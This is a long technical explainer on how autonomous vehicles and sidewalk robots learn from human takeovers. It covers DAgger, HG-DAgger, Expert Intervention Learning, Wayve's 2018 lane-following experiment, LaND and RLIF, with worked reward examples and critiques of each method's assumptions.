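# How autonomous vehicles learn to drive from human takeovers

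## What a takeover tells a learning vehicle

Automated vehicles use sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. In many of them, a person still sits at the wheel, watches the road and can take control at any moment. This person is either the driver of a privately owned car with driver assistance or a safety driver, who supervises the system in a test vehicle and steps in when it fails. A takeover happens when either of them takes control from the automated system. Many research papers call this an intervention. Disengagement is a broader term for any logged end of automated control, whether the person or the system caused it.

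Developers count disengagements to judge how safe a vehicle is. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used takeovers to train the driving software. Takeovers are useful for training because they usually happen when something is going wrong, and the next few seconds of the recording show what a competent person did about it.

### How control changes hands

How a driver takes control and hands it back differs from car to car. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a production speed-control function from Porsche. Pressing the accelerator overrides the function until the driver releases the pedal. Pressing the brake switches it off until the driver switches it on again. In the steering experiments in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the driver took control of the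 test car by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button.

A single preference can produce several takeovers in the data. One driver in the Porsche recordings pressed the accelerator four times in a row while the car slowed for two successive speed limits, and explained afterwards that he or she would have liked a later, smoother deceleration.

What the vehicle records around the event matters just as much. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that save a 60-second segment for every takeover, from 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. Each segment contains the camera and laser-scanner data, information about the scene, the driving model's outputs and the driver's correction. An engineer can therefore compare the path the model planned with the path the person drove. No log shows what would have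 happened if the driver had not taken over.

### States, actions and values on a street with a parked van

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h has begun to drift right, toward a van parked about 33 metres ahead. At this speed it will reach the van in four seconds.

The *state* is the description of the situation that the software acts on. In Kelly and colleagues' experiments, it was a short list of numbers: the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. The *action* is a steering angle and a speed command. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns a state into an action, and it is now almost always a neural network.

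Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on the consequences of its own actions, and for that somebody has to write down a *reward*, a number that scores each step. Let the reward be 1 for every second of normal progress and −100 for hitting the van, which also ends the drive. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones: a discount factor, say 0.9, multiplies the reward once for each second of delay. The sum is the *discounted return*. If the car holds its course, it collects four good seconds and then the crash:

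1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 − 100 × 0.6561 ≈ −62

If the car steers back to the middle of the lane and stays there, the rewards of 1 continue indefinitely and their discounted sum is 10. A *value function* estimates this sum for taking a given action in a given state and then letting the policy drive. Four seconds before a collision would occur, an accurate value function would give about −62 for "hold course" and 10 for "steer left". The policy then shifts toward actions with higher values.

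The value function can learn this from single steps rather than whole drives. Each step is stored as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and its target value is the reward plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the next state. One second further into the drift, holding course is worth about −70, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × (−70), which again gives about −62. This is how the crash lowers the estimated values of the moments that led to it.

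A *replay buffer* stores such records. Learning from it is *off-policy* when its actions may come from a driver other than the current policy, such as an older version of the policy or a person. This makes off-policy methods suitable for learning from takeovers. In the simulator experiments that Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, when a participant turned the steering wheel, their action completely replaced the policy's and went into the same buffer as the policy's own actions.

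### Why copying good driving is not enough

Instead of using rewards, a vehicle can learn by copying people who already drive well. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which records a driver and trains a network to predict the driver's action from the state. Because a good driver never drifts toward the van, the recordings contain no examples of that state. A network that makes one small steering error can therefore end up in a situation it has learned nothing about, make a larger error there, and so on.

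*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how badly a system that copies an expert driver can do. Suppose a drive consists of T actions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the situations that the *expert* meets. Then the copy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. T is squared because there are T opportunities for a first error, and after it the copy may be wrong for all the remaining steps.

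At ten actions a second, a ten-second drive has T = 100. With a disagreement rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps out of 100. A 100-second drive has T = 1,000, and the bound is 100 times larger, at 1,000 bad steps, which is every step of the drive.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert drives and the learner copies, as before. Then the learner drives, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner gets into, and those labels join the dataset. A new policy trains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the *learner* reaches, and u is the largest number of costly steps that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from there on. If u is 5, the bounds for the two drives above are 0.5 and 5 costly steps, leaving out the constant.

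The improvement depends on several conditions, most importantly that u is small. If the car drifts half a metre toward a van, a competent driver who takes the wheel at once can easily correct it, so u is small. If the wrong action makes the car hit the van, no expert can undo it. In the worst case, u grows with T and the advantage disappears. The theorem also requires unlimited driving data in each round and a training procedure whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The number of rounds must grow roughly with u times T, and running thousands of rounds on a car is impractical.

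In practice, far fewer rounds of training can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. More laps by the human player did not help the cloned controller, because the laps were alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which used one lap of training per round, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

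Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can also achieve an error that grows only with T, rather than T², if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They also showed that, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, letting the learner drive during training brings no improvement without further assumptions about the policies. But they assume that the network could represent the expert exactly. This assumption fits human drivers poorly, because they notice things that never reach the network's inputs, and Foster and colleagues expect interactive training to have real benefits in practice.

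I would put more weight on experiments such as *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, for a simulated driving challenge run by NVIDIA. The gain came from training samples in which the policy corrected its own sideways errors. Longer training and targets taken from human driving logs produced no measurable improvement.

### Letting the person decide when to drive

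DAgger is awkward to use in a real car because the expert has to supply correct steering while a half-trained policy is driving. The expert's steering wheel either does nothing or works only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer badly under those conditions because they rely on feeling the car respond. When control is intermittent, drivers perceive a lag in the steering and overcorrect for it.

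In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a variant of DAgger, the human expert decides when to switch control. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, keeps uninterrupted control until the car is safe again, and returns control to the policy. HG-DAgger adds only the expert's actions during these recoveries to the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. The expert saw the simulated vehicles on a display and steered with an auxiliary wheel, while a safety driver watched the actual surroundings. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions. In the final tests, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger had no collisions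 and stayed on the road. The tests covered five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for statistical significance.

The timing of the takeovers was also informative. The policy was an ensemble of networks, and the researchers logged how strongly the networks disagreed whenever the expert stepped in. They derived a risk threshold from those values. In simulation, drives that began above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that began below it.

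### Three signals in one takeover

In the van example, the vehicle keeps its lane well for twenty seconds before it begins to drift at second 0. At second 4 the driver turns the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane, and returns control at second 7.

HG-DAgger learns from seconds 4 to 7 and discards the rest. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use all of it. Their method learns a score for each combination of state and action, where a low score is good, and turns the episode into three requirements:

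- The policy's last actions before the takeover were bad, so their scores must lie above a fixed threshold.
- The driver's actions were better than the alternatives, so each must score lower than any other action in the same state.
- The stretch without a takeover was acceptable, so its scores must lie at or below the threshold. The driver might have steered differently, but not differently enough to bother.

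Each requirement rests on an assumption about the driver. Labelling the car's last actions before a takeover as bad assumes that the driver had a reason to take over and reacted within a known time. Someone has to choose how much of the driving before the takeover to label bad. If the car drifts for four seconds before the driver takes over, a two-second window labels the first half of the drift as acceptable, while a six-second window labels two seconds of good lane-keeping as bad. Spencer and colleagues went back 15 steps, about three metres, on a one-tenth-scale car. Ren and colleagues use six seconds for production cars, whose drivers sometimes take over late or when nothing is wrong.

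Calling the driver's actions better assumes that the correction was skilful. A driver who notices the van late may jerk the wheel, and the learner will copy that movement. A policy that trains only on recoveries can also become very good at swerving away from vans without learning to stay away from them. Spencer and colleagues prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for a takeover.

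Their small robot car showed a mild form of this on a right-hand turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 223 samples of human control, fewer than the 311 that Expert Intervention Learning needed, but its final policy weaved, with steering about 60% jerkier. Behavioural cloning still had not learned to avoid collisions after 24 complete demonstrations. The test used one corner and an expert who was careful to be consistent, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary drivers.

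Treating a period without a takeover as approval assumes that the driver was watching and had a sensible tolerance for error. If the driver spent seconds 0 to 3 looking at a phone, part of the drift may enter the data as acceptable. Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of a simulated expert. A very passive expert gave the learner too little to learn from, while a very strict one kept it out of the situations where it would have learned fastest. In a separate racing game, an expert's inconsistent standards limited the learner's performance. *MILE* (2025) criticizes this whole group of methods for using the absence of a takeover without modeling why the person didn't intervene.

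### Where the methods differ

Using a reward is one way to rely less on the person. Wu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pulls the policy toward the person's action, but only where the value function rates that action above the policy's own. The pull also weakens as training goes on. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar check to the actions of an expert controller. With such a check, the driver's wrench of the wheel would have little effect if the value function were already accurate enough to rate it below the policy's own action, but early in training it may well not be.

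Other methods don't use a hand-written reward. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) derives proxy values from the takeovers and trains on them with RL methods. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) treats the takeover signal as an implicit reward, but learns by weighted regression, a form of copying in which some samples count for more.

The timing of policy updates also matters. In online learning, the policy changes while the vehicle is being driven, so the person soon experiences the effects of their corrections. In offline post-training, engineers update an already trained model later, using stored logs. This is slower, but it leaves time to test the new version before it is driven on a road. DAgger and its relatives alternate between driving and retraining. Theorists call these methods online in a different sense, because the learner's own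 driving determines which situations the expert labels.

| Method | When the policy changes | Hand-written reward? | What it does with the person's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Between rounds of driving | No | Copies the expert's labels for situations the learner reached |
| HG-DAgger | Between rounds of driving | No | Copies the person's actions during takeovers |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Between rounds of driving | No | Fits a score to all three signals |
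| Wu and colleagues | During driving, in a simulator | Yes | Stores the person's actions and copies those with higher estimated value |
| Huang and colleagues | During driving, in a simulator | No | Derives proxy values from takeovers |
| Ren and colleagues | Offline, from fleet logs | No | Learns to rank possible paths, then trains the model to copy the preferred ones |

Several of these methods are not RL in the strict sense, even where they use the same notation. Expert Intervention Learning uses a function called Q, the usual symbol for a value function, but Spencer and colleagues point out that it is not based on a reward and does not add up future consequences. It can rank steering left above holding course next to the van, but it does not estimate how bad the crash would be.

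## The car that learned to follow a lane in 2018

In 2018, the British company Wayve taught a car to follow a lane by treating human takeovers as the sign that the car had made a mistake. The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric vehicle, with one camera at the front of its roof. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how it learned on a 250-metre stretch of private road. Its neural network started with random parameters, and all the training on the road ran on a computer inside the car.

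The car earned reward for moving forward, and a takeover ended the attempt. The car did not learn from how the safety driver steered after taking over, whereas HG-DAgger learns from that steering.

Kendall and colleagues call their experiment the first application of deep RL, meaning RL with multi-layer neural networks, to a full-sized autonomous vehicle. As they acknowledge, Riedmiller and colleagues had already used a simpler kind of RL to train a real vehicle to follow a path of GPS coordinates in an area without obstacles. That vehicle's reward depended on how far it strayed from the path, whereas the Twizy's reward needed no map and no measurement of the car's position in the lane.

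### An actor and a critic

At each step, the network received the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. It returned a steering command between −1 and 1 and a target speed. NVIDIA, which made the on-board computer, reports in *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* (2018) that the network had 10,000 parameters. That is very few for a network that works from images.

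Kendall and colleagues chose deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm, because they wanted to show that it needed no special adaptation. DDPG trains two functions together. The *actor* is the policy, which is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same command. The *critic* is the value function for the actor's driving.

The critic learns from single steps, as in the van example. Its target for each step is

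reward + 0.9 × (1 − d) × estimated value of the next state and the actor's action there

where d is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. A takeover sets d to 1, which removes all future reward from the target.

The actor learns from the critic. DDPG calculates whether the critic's estimate would rise or fall if the steering command moved slightly left or right, then adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the estimate. It uses this method because steering angles form a continuous range, so the software can't try every angle and pick the best.

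Both functions train on records from a replay buffer. The Wayve team used a version that draws a record more often if the critic's last prediction for it was far from the target. New records have top priority, so each one is used in training at least once.

An actor that always gave its current best command would rarely find out whether another command works better. During training, the software therefore added random noise to the actor's output:

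new noise = old noise + θ × (μ − old noise) + σ × a random number

The θ term pulls the noise back toward its mean μ, and σ sets the size of the random pushes. In simulation, θ was 0.6 and σ was 0.4. The team then adjusted the noise for the real car, partly with the safety driver in mind. Small noise that returns quickly to its mean is easier for the driver to anticipate, but larger noise takes the car into a wider range of situations.

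### How the safety driver ran the training

A person has to return a real car to the start of the road, whereas a simulator can reset it instantly. The safety driver therefore controlled the whole procedure through four tasks: train, test, undo and done.

In a train task, the car drove with noise until the episode ended, and the software then updated the actor and critic. A test task ran the actor without noise or learning. Separate test tasks were necessary because the noise settings came from the simulator and gave the noise a half-life of 250 episodes, so it had hardly faded by the end of a training run of only a few dozen episodes. The team continued training until the reward in the test tasks stopped increasing. The done task could end the experiment at any point.

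An episode ended when the driver braked, accelerated, steered, switched off the automation or pressed the emergency stop. It also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver then took about 10 seconds to bring the car back to the middle of the lane, while the computer spent about 25 seconds on 250 training updates.

The undo task dealt with takeovers that were not the car's fault. Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the road, and the safety driver had to take control even if the Twizy was steering correctly in the middle of its lane. Undo discarded the episode and restored the model to its state before the episode. Without it, the buffer would record that good steering led to the end of all reward, and the critic would lower its estimate for the behaviour the team wanted.

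This solution relies on a person who knows why the takeover happened and says so immediately. The production cars in Ren and colleagues' study also record takeovers when nothing was wrong, but their drivers have no undo button.

When the driver steps in also matters. Kendall and colleagues found in simulation that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. If the driver waits until the car has almost left the road, the buffer fills with poor driving that still earned reward.

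### What the reward was worth

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. Kendall and colleagues describe the value of a state as the average distance the car will travel before an infraction. That description is exact only if future rewards count in full, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

Suppose the car drives at a constant speed v and the safety driver will take over after n more steps. On the last step, the car earns v and the episode ends, so the value is v. One step earlier it is v + 0.9v = 1.9v, and one step before that it is v + 0.9 × 1.9v = 2.71v. In general, the sum is

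v + 0.9v + 0.81v + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹v = 10v(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However long the car drives, this never exceeds 10v. A diagram of the on-board system labels its loop 10 Hz, or ten cycles per second. If each cycle was one step, the values at the top speed of 10 km/h were as follows:

| Steps until takeover | Time | Distance | Value without discounting | Value with discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 s | 1.4 m | 5v | 4.1v |
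| 10 | 1 s | 2.8 m | 10v | 6.5v |
| 20 | 2 s | 5.6 m | 20v | 8.8v |
| 50 | 5 s | 14 m | 50v | 9.95v |
| 900 | 90 s | 250 m | 900v | 10v |

Without discounting, driving the whole road would be worth 18 times as much as driving 14 metres of it, but with the discount it is worth only about half a percent more. The car was therefore in effect learning to avoid a takeover in the next few seconds. This is enough for following a lane at walking or jogging speed, because a steering error shows up almost at once and a car that keeps avoiding takeovers for the next few seconds ends up driving the whole road.

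The short horizon also makes learning easier because the critic only has to link a takeover to the few actions just before it, which are the most likely to have caused it. But a discount of 0.9 per tenth of a second would give almost no weight to the later effects of decisions such as choosing a lane well before a junction.

A takeover carries no penalty of its own in this scheme, unlike the crash in the van example, which subtracted 100 points. The car loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned afterward, at most 10v. It loses the same amount for drifting gently over a lane marking as for heading toward a pedestrian, if the driver takes over at the same moment.

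Higher speed can even make up for a takeover. A car that drives safely at 4 km/h has a value of 10 × 4 = 40. A car that drives at 10 km/h and needs a takeover after five steps has a value of 4.1 × 10 = 41, so training would slightly favor the second car. On the Twizy's road, a policy could avoid this trade-off by learning to steer well at full speed.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

The team trained two versions on the road. One worked directly from the camera's pixels. The other first compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. The autoencoder needs no labels because it learns by comparing the rebuilt image with the original. It trained on five episodes of random driving, and the actor and critic then took the short list as input.

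For comparison, the team also tested random steering and a policy that drove straight ahead at constant speed.

| Driver | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement in the test | Disengagements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| RL from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
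| RL from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

A baseline car that drove straight needed help about every 23 metres, so the road required steering. For both baselines, the distance per disengagement is 250 metres divided by the number of disengagements. The 143.2 metres for the pixel version does not fit that formula, and Kendall and colleagues give no separate calculation for it.

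With compressed images, the car drove the whole route without a disengagement after 11 episodes. It had driven less than the length of the road in training, so at least 54 metres of the test route were new to it if the table includes all the training driving. It had therefore learned something more general than a sequence of steering movements for one place, although the new stretch was part of the same road.

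This small amount of driving was enough partly because the algorithm reused the data heavily. At 10 km/h, a car covers 195.5 metres in about 70 seconds and produces roughly 700 records at ten per second. Each round of training drew 250 batches of 64 records, or 16,000 draws in total, so a typical record was used many times.

Compressing the images had made little difference in the simulator, where the algorithm reliably learned to follow a lane from raw images within 10 episodes. On the road, the version that used raw images needed 35 episodes and still failed once in its test. Kendall and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater visual complexity of the real world. An actor that starts from raw images has to learn which parts of them matter while it learns to steer, and takeovers provide very little information for doing both.

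The autoencoder only partly solves this. It keeps whatever helps to redraw the image, and a large patch of sky may matter more for that than a thin lane marking. Kendall and colleagues expected that a better compression would also need to use the rewards and takeovers, which indicate what matters for driving.

The experiment supports only the claim that a standard RL algorithm can learn to keep a real car in its lane from a few minutes of driving and a person's takeovers. The car drove on one short road at no more than 10 km/h and never had to follow a route or deal with traffic. The table gives the best result for each version but not how much results varied between attempts, so the gap between 11 and 35 episodes could be partly luck. The team also did not test a policy that copied human driving on the same road. Later work compared this approach with LaND, a robot that learned from takeovers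 by learning to predict them.

The network learned "from scratch" in the sense that its parameters were random at the start, but the team had already used its simulator to choose the learning rate, the discount factor, the noise and the number of updates per episode. The 15 minutes don't include that simulated driving. Even NVIDIA cautioned, in its own announcement of the result, that nobody had trained a car to drive itself in 20 minutes. The paper's title, "Learning to Drive in a Day", was also an ambition. Lane following took less than half an hour, and Kendall and colleagues ended by asking what a day might achieve.

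### Why the car might avoid right turns

Kendall and colleagues saw a flaw in rewarding the car for how far it drove before a takeover. The car could earn a high reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, and they gave the example of turning right in the UK, where the turn crosses oncoming traffic.

The formula for the reward shows why. Suppose that driving straight on at a junction is safe and worth 10v. If the car turns right, there is a probability p that the safety driver takes over after five steps, and otherwise the car carries on safely at the same speed. The value of turning right is

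p × 4.1v + (1 − p) × 10v = 10v − 5.9pv

This is below 10v for any p above zero. Even a car that needs help in only one right turn out of a hundred would earn more reward on average by going straight, because it gets no reward for reaching a destination. Slowing down for the turn would lower this value further.

Kendall and colleagues suggested making the reward depend on a navigation command. If the command is "turn right", going straight no longer counts as success, and the car has to find the best way to turn. The Twizy followed a lane on a fixed stretch of road, so its tests could not show whether a car trained without such commands would actually avoid turns.

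A command would not teach the car to wait. A stationary car earns no reward, and a five-second stop at a red light discounts the value of driving on from 10v to about 0.05v. Running the light and losing control to the safety driver half a second later is worth 4.1v. The car would therefore learn to run the light unless the driver took over before it moved. A longer horizon or a penalty for takeovers would help, but either would require the hand-tuning that the simple reward was supposed to avoid.

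Another problem is that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rarer. A car that needs help every 100 metres provides 10,000 takeovers in 1,000 kilometres of driving, while one that needs help every 10,000 kilometres will probably provide none.

### What Wayve expected and what it did next

In its 2018 announcement, Wayve imagined a fleet of cars that began at "95% the quality of a human driver" and improved by learning from its safety drivers' takeovers. According to Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, the company suggested that such a system might reach 96% after a day, 98% after a week and 99% after a month, and become "super-human" after a few months. Wayve based this optimism on a comparison, quoted by New Atlas, with the AI company DeepMind, which had used deep RL to surpass people at Go, chess and computer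 games.

Wayve's figures were hypothetical, and the company did not define driving quality in a way that anyone could check. It also assumed that the fleet already drove nearly as well as a person. The Twizy experiment did not show how to reach that level, and a fleet that reached it would have faced the shortage of takeovers that Kendall and colleagues described the same year. Running many cars at once could partly offset the shortage, but each new takeover would still require a longer supervised drive.

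Wayve's *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes networks trained to imitate about 30 hours of human driving, recorded over six months in a European city. The networks received commands to turn left, turn right or go straight, so they could not avoid difficult turns. In tests on two routes of about a kilometre each, the best version drove 306 metres per takeover in manoeuvres without the test's lead car and 191 metres when following it. These distances look similar to the Twizy's 250 metres, but these cars had to handle junctions, parked vehicles and other road users.

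Wayve trained this system only on demonstrations and used takeovers to measure its performance. Hawke and colleagues called learning from corrective takeovers a "vital direction for future work". Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) listed two ways to do this: the takeover could serve as a negative signal for reinforcement learning, and the driver's correction as an example to copy. The company expected a robust policy to need both demonstrations and mistakes.

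One result suggested that recording more ordinary driving would be worthwhile. A single-camera version trained on all the data drove 222 metres per takeover. The distance fell to 154 metres with three quarters of the data, 67 with half and 44 with a quarter. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of quantity, because the team removed the most recent recordings first and the cars drove better in conditions close to those in the recordings. Even so, it suggested that the team could improve the policy without putting a half-trained one on the road. Hawke and colleagues named the time and safety precautions needed for such drives as a major constraint.

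By 2021, the company had become openly sceptical of the approach it had started with. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), which Kendall co-wrote, called online and on-policy learning "unlikely to have impact beyond toy reasoning problems". On-policy learning uses only the driving of the current policy, so every improvement requires new drives, which the paper described as slow and expensive. DDPG can learn from older records, but all of the Twizy's training data still had to come from its own driving. The paper still listed a suitable driving reward among the field's unsolved challenges, since a system that only copies people may struggle to drive better than they do.

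Wayve has since built its training around recorded data on a much larger scale. In 2025, Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reported that the company's models trained on tens of petabytes of data, much of it from professional drivers and safety drivers, and some from partner companies' delivery vans. Wayve also generates synthetic video of events too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions. A funding statement that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published in 2026 describes a model trained on data from more than 70 countries. The safety drivers' recordings may well include takeovers, but Kendall did not say in his interview with Ingenia whether Wayve treats them differently in training.

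On 3 September 2026, Wayve (2026) and the ride-hailing company Uber began offering supervised autonomous rides in London. They had safety authorisation for 15 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, and could not give a date for removing the safety operators. In June, Wayve executive Kaity Fischer had said that supervision would let the company build a safety case and a track record before the operators left the cars (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). Two days before the launch, a safety operator briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration for journalists. Fischer told them that this was exactly why the service was starting with safety operators.

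## Robots that learned to predict takeovers

Two years after Wayve's experiment, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a small wheeled robot to stay on the sidewalk. The robot learned to predict when the person following it would take over, and it steered to make that less likely. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), short for "learning to navigate from disengagements", describes the method. Only the person could end automated control, so every disengagement in this experiment was a takeover.

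The network in LaND predicts whether the person will be in control one step later, two steps later, and so on. Anyone can check these predictions against a log afterward, unlike the discounted future reward that the critic in Wayve's car estimated.

### A takeover every nine metres

The robot, a Clearpath Jackal, carried one wide-angle camera. A person walked nearby with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do one of these. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched the automation back on. Every half metre, the robot saved the camera image, the commanded change of heading and whether the person was in control.

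Kahn and colleagues collected 17.4 km of driving in six hours. That gave them 34,800 records and 1,926 takeovers, or one takeover every nine metres. The robot often drove badly, so the log contained plenty of mistakes to learn from.

Several policies did the driving, including those that later served as comparisons. The network could use all of it because its training was off-policy.

### From a picture to a steering command

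The network takes in the current image and a planned sequence of heading changes. One part turns the image into a list of numbers. Another part starts from those numbers, processes the heading changes one at a time, and after each one gives the probability that the person will be in control at that step.

Training compares these probabilities with the recorded outcomes. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If the person took over, the penalty is 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1.

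Kahn and colleagues changed the standard training procedure by filling half of each training batch with sequences that ended in a takeover. They did this because there was only one takeover for every 18 records, so a network that always predicted "no takeover" would usually have been right. The change probably makes the predicted probabilities too high. This does little harm while the robot only compares plans, but the probabilities should not be read as actual risks.

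The researchers also padded sequences that a takeover cut short. If the network plans eight steps ahead and the person takes over at the third, the training procedure fills the remaining five steps with random heading changes from the log and labels them all as human control. This teaches the network that no later steering undoes a takeover. Without padding, training would have left out the images from just before each takeover, which are the most useful ones.

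The robot's software samples thousands of possible sequences of heading changes, adds up the predicted probabilities for each, and picks the sequence with the lowest sum. The robot makes only the first heading change, then takes a new image and plans again. The software can also penalize sequences that stray from a desired direction, such as "turn left at the corner". Kahn and colleagues set this penalty to zero because their routes had no junctions.

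In this example, a robot chooses between two sequences with made-up probabilities. A parked bicycle is two metres ahead, and steering left takes the robot closer to the kerb.

| Distance ahead | Go straight | Steer left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 m | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 m | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 m | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 m | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.82 | 0.56 |

The robot steers left, although going straight is safer for the first metre.

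Because of the padding, the sum estimates how many of the five steps the person will spend in control, so an early takeover counts for more than a late one. A plan with a 25% chance of a takeover at the first step, and no risk after that, scores 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A plan that is certain to end in a takeover at the fifth step scores 1, so the robot chooses it. On a sidewalk this is usually sensible, since the robot replans constantly and may find a way to avoid the takeover before the fifth step.

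### How far it got

Kahn and colleagues tested the robot on 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data. They compared it with behavioural cloning and their own version of Wayve's 2018 method, both trained on the same log. The right-hand column is 2.3 km divided by each reported distance.

| Method | Metres per takeover | Implied takeovers in 2.3 km |
|---|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 | 26 |
| Behavioural cloning | 13.4 | 172 |
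| Wayve's 2018 method, re-implemented | 2.0 | 1,150 |

A third of LaND's uninterrupted stretches were longer than 50 metres, and one exceeded 400 metres. Neither of the other methods reached 50 metres.

The comparison is less fair than it looks. Wayve had not published its code, so Kahn and colleagues combined existing implementations of the image compression and the learning algorithm. They replaced Wayve's reward for speed with a reward of −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. Most importantly, their version learned from a fixed log, while the Twizy had tried each new policy on the road and learned from the result. An actor that can't test its policy may settle on actions that the critic overrates, and nothing in the log corrects the mistake. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate the earlier methods exactly.

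Behavioural cloning was also at a disadvantage because it copied the robot's own driving, excluding the last two metres before each takeover, rather than a skilled person's. The result shows that LaND made better use of a log full of mistakes, but not that it would beat a policy cloned from good demonstrations.

More data seemed to help. On another 1.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot drove 101.2 metres per takeover, or about 13 takeovers in all. After training on the recordings from that drive, it drove 218.3 metres per takeover on the same stretch, or about 6 takeovers. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. And because the robot was retested where it had trained, the improvement may reflect familiarity with that stretch rather than better driving in general.

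Sidewalk robots still need takeovers. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports that its model needed four takeovers in a 400-metre navigation task, compared with 19 and 11 for two versions of an earlier model.

### When the person notices the mistake but corrects it badly

LaND's robot chose only its heading and looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turned the same takeover signal into a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An off-policy algorithm then trains on all the driving, including the person's.

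Luo and colleagues' motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver was right to take over, but copying the braking would be no better than copying a late swerve around the van. They want the policy to avoid the situation altogether.

The parked van shows how the reward does this. The car drifts toward the van from second 0, and the driver brakes hard at second 4. With one step per second, the step from second 3 to second 4 gets a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding course at second 0 has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73. Steering back to the middle of the lane at second 0 has a value of 0 because it leads to no takeover. The policy therefore learns to correct the drift four seconds before the driver braked.

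This works only if the *timing* of takeovers carries information. Luo and colleagues model a person whose ability to drive is separate from their ability to judge how good an action is. The person nearly always takes over when the policy's action looks worse than their own by more than a tolerance δ, and rarely does so otherwise. A passenger who can't drive well but can recognize danger would fit this model.

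Under these assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of (shortfall of the person's driving, shortfall of the person's standard) + δε / (1 − γ)

The person's standard is the policy they have in mind when they judge. The term ε is how often the learned policy disagrees with the person or that standard, and γ is the discount factor. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the shortfall of the person's driving.

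Suppose a perfect drive is worth 100 points, the person's own driving 60, and driving that fully meets the person's standard 90. With δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 1. The shortfall is then at most 11 points with RLIF and at most 41 with DAgger. The two limits are the same if the person's own driving fully meets their standard. A lower limit is a better guarantee, but it doesn't mean that RLIF will do better in every case.

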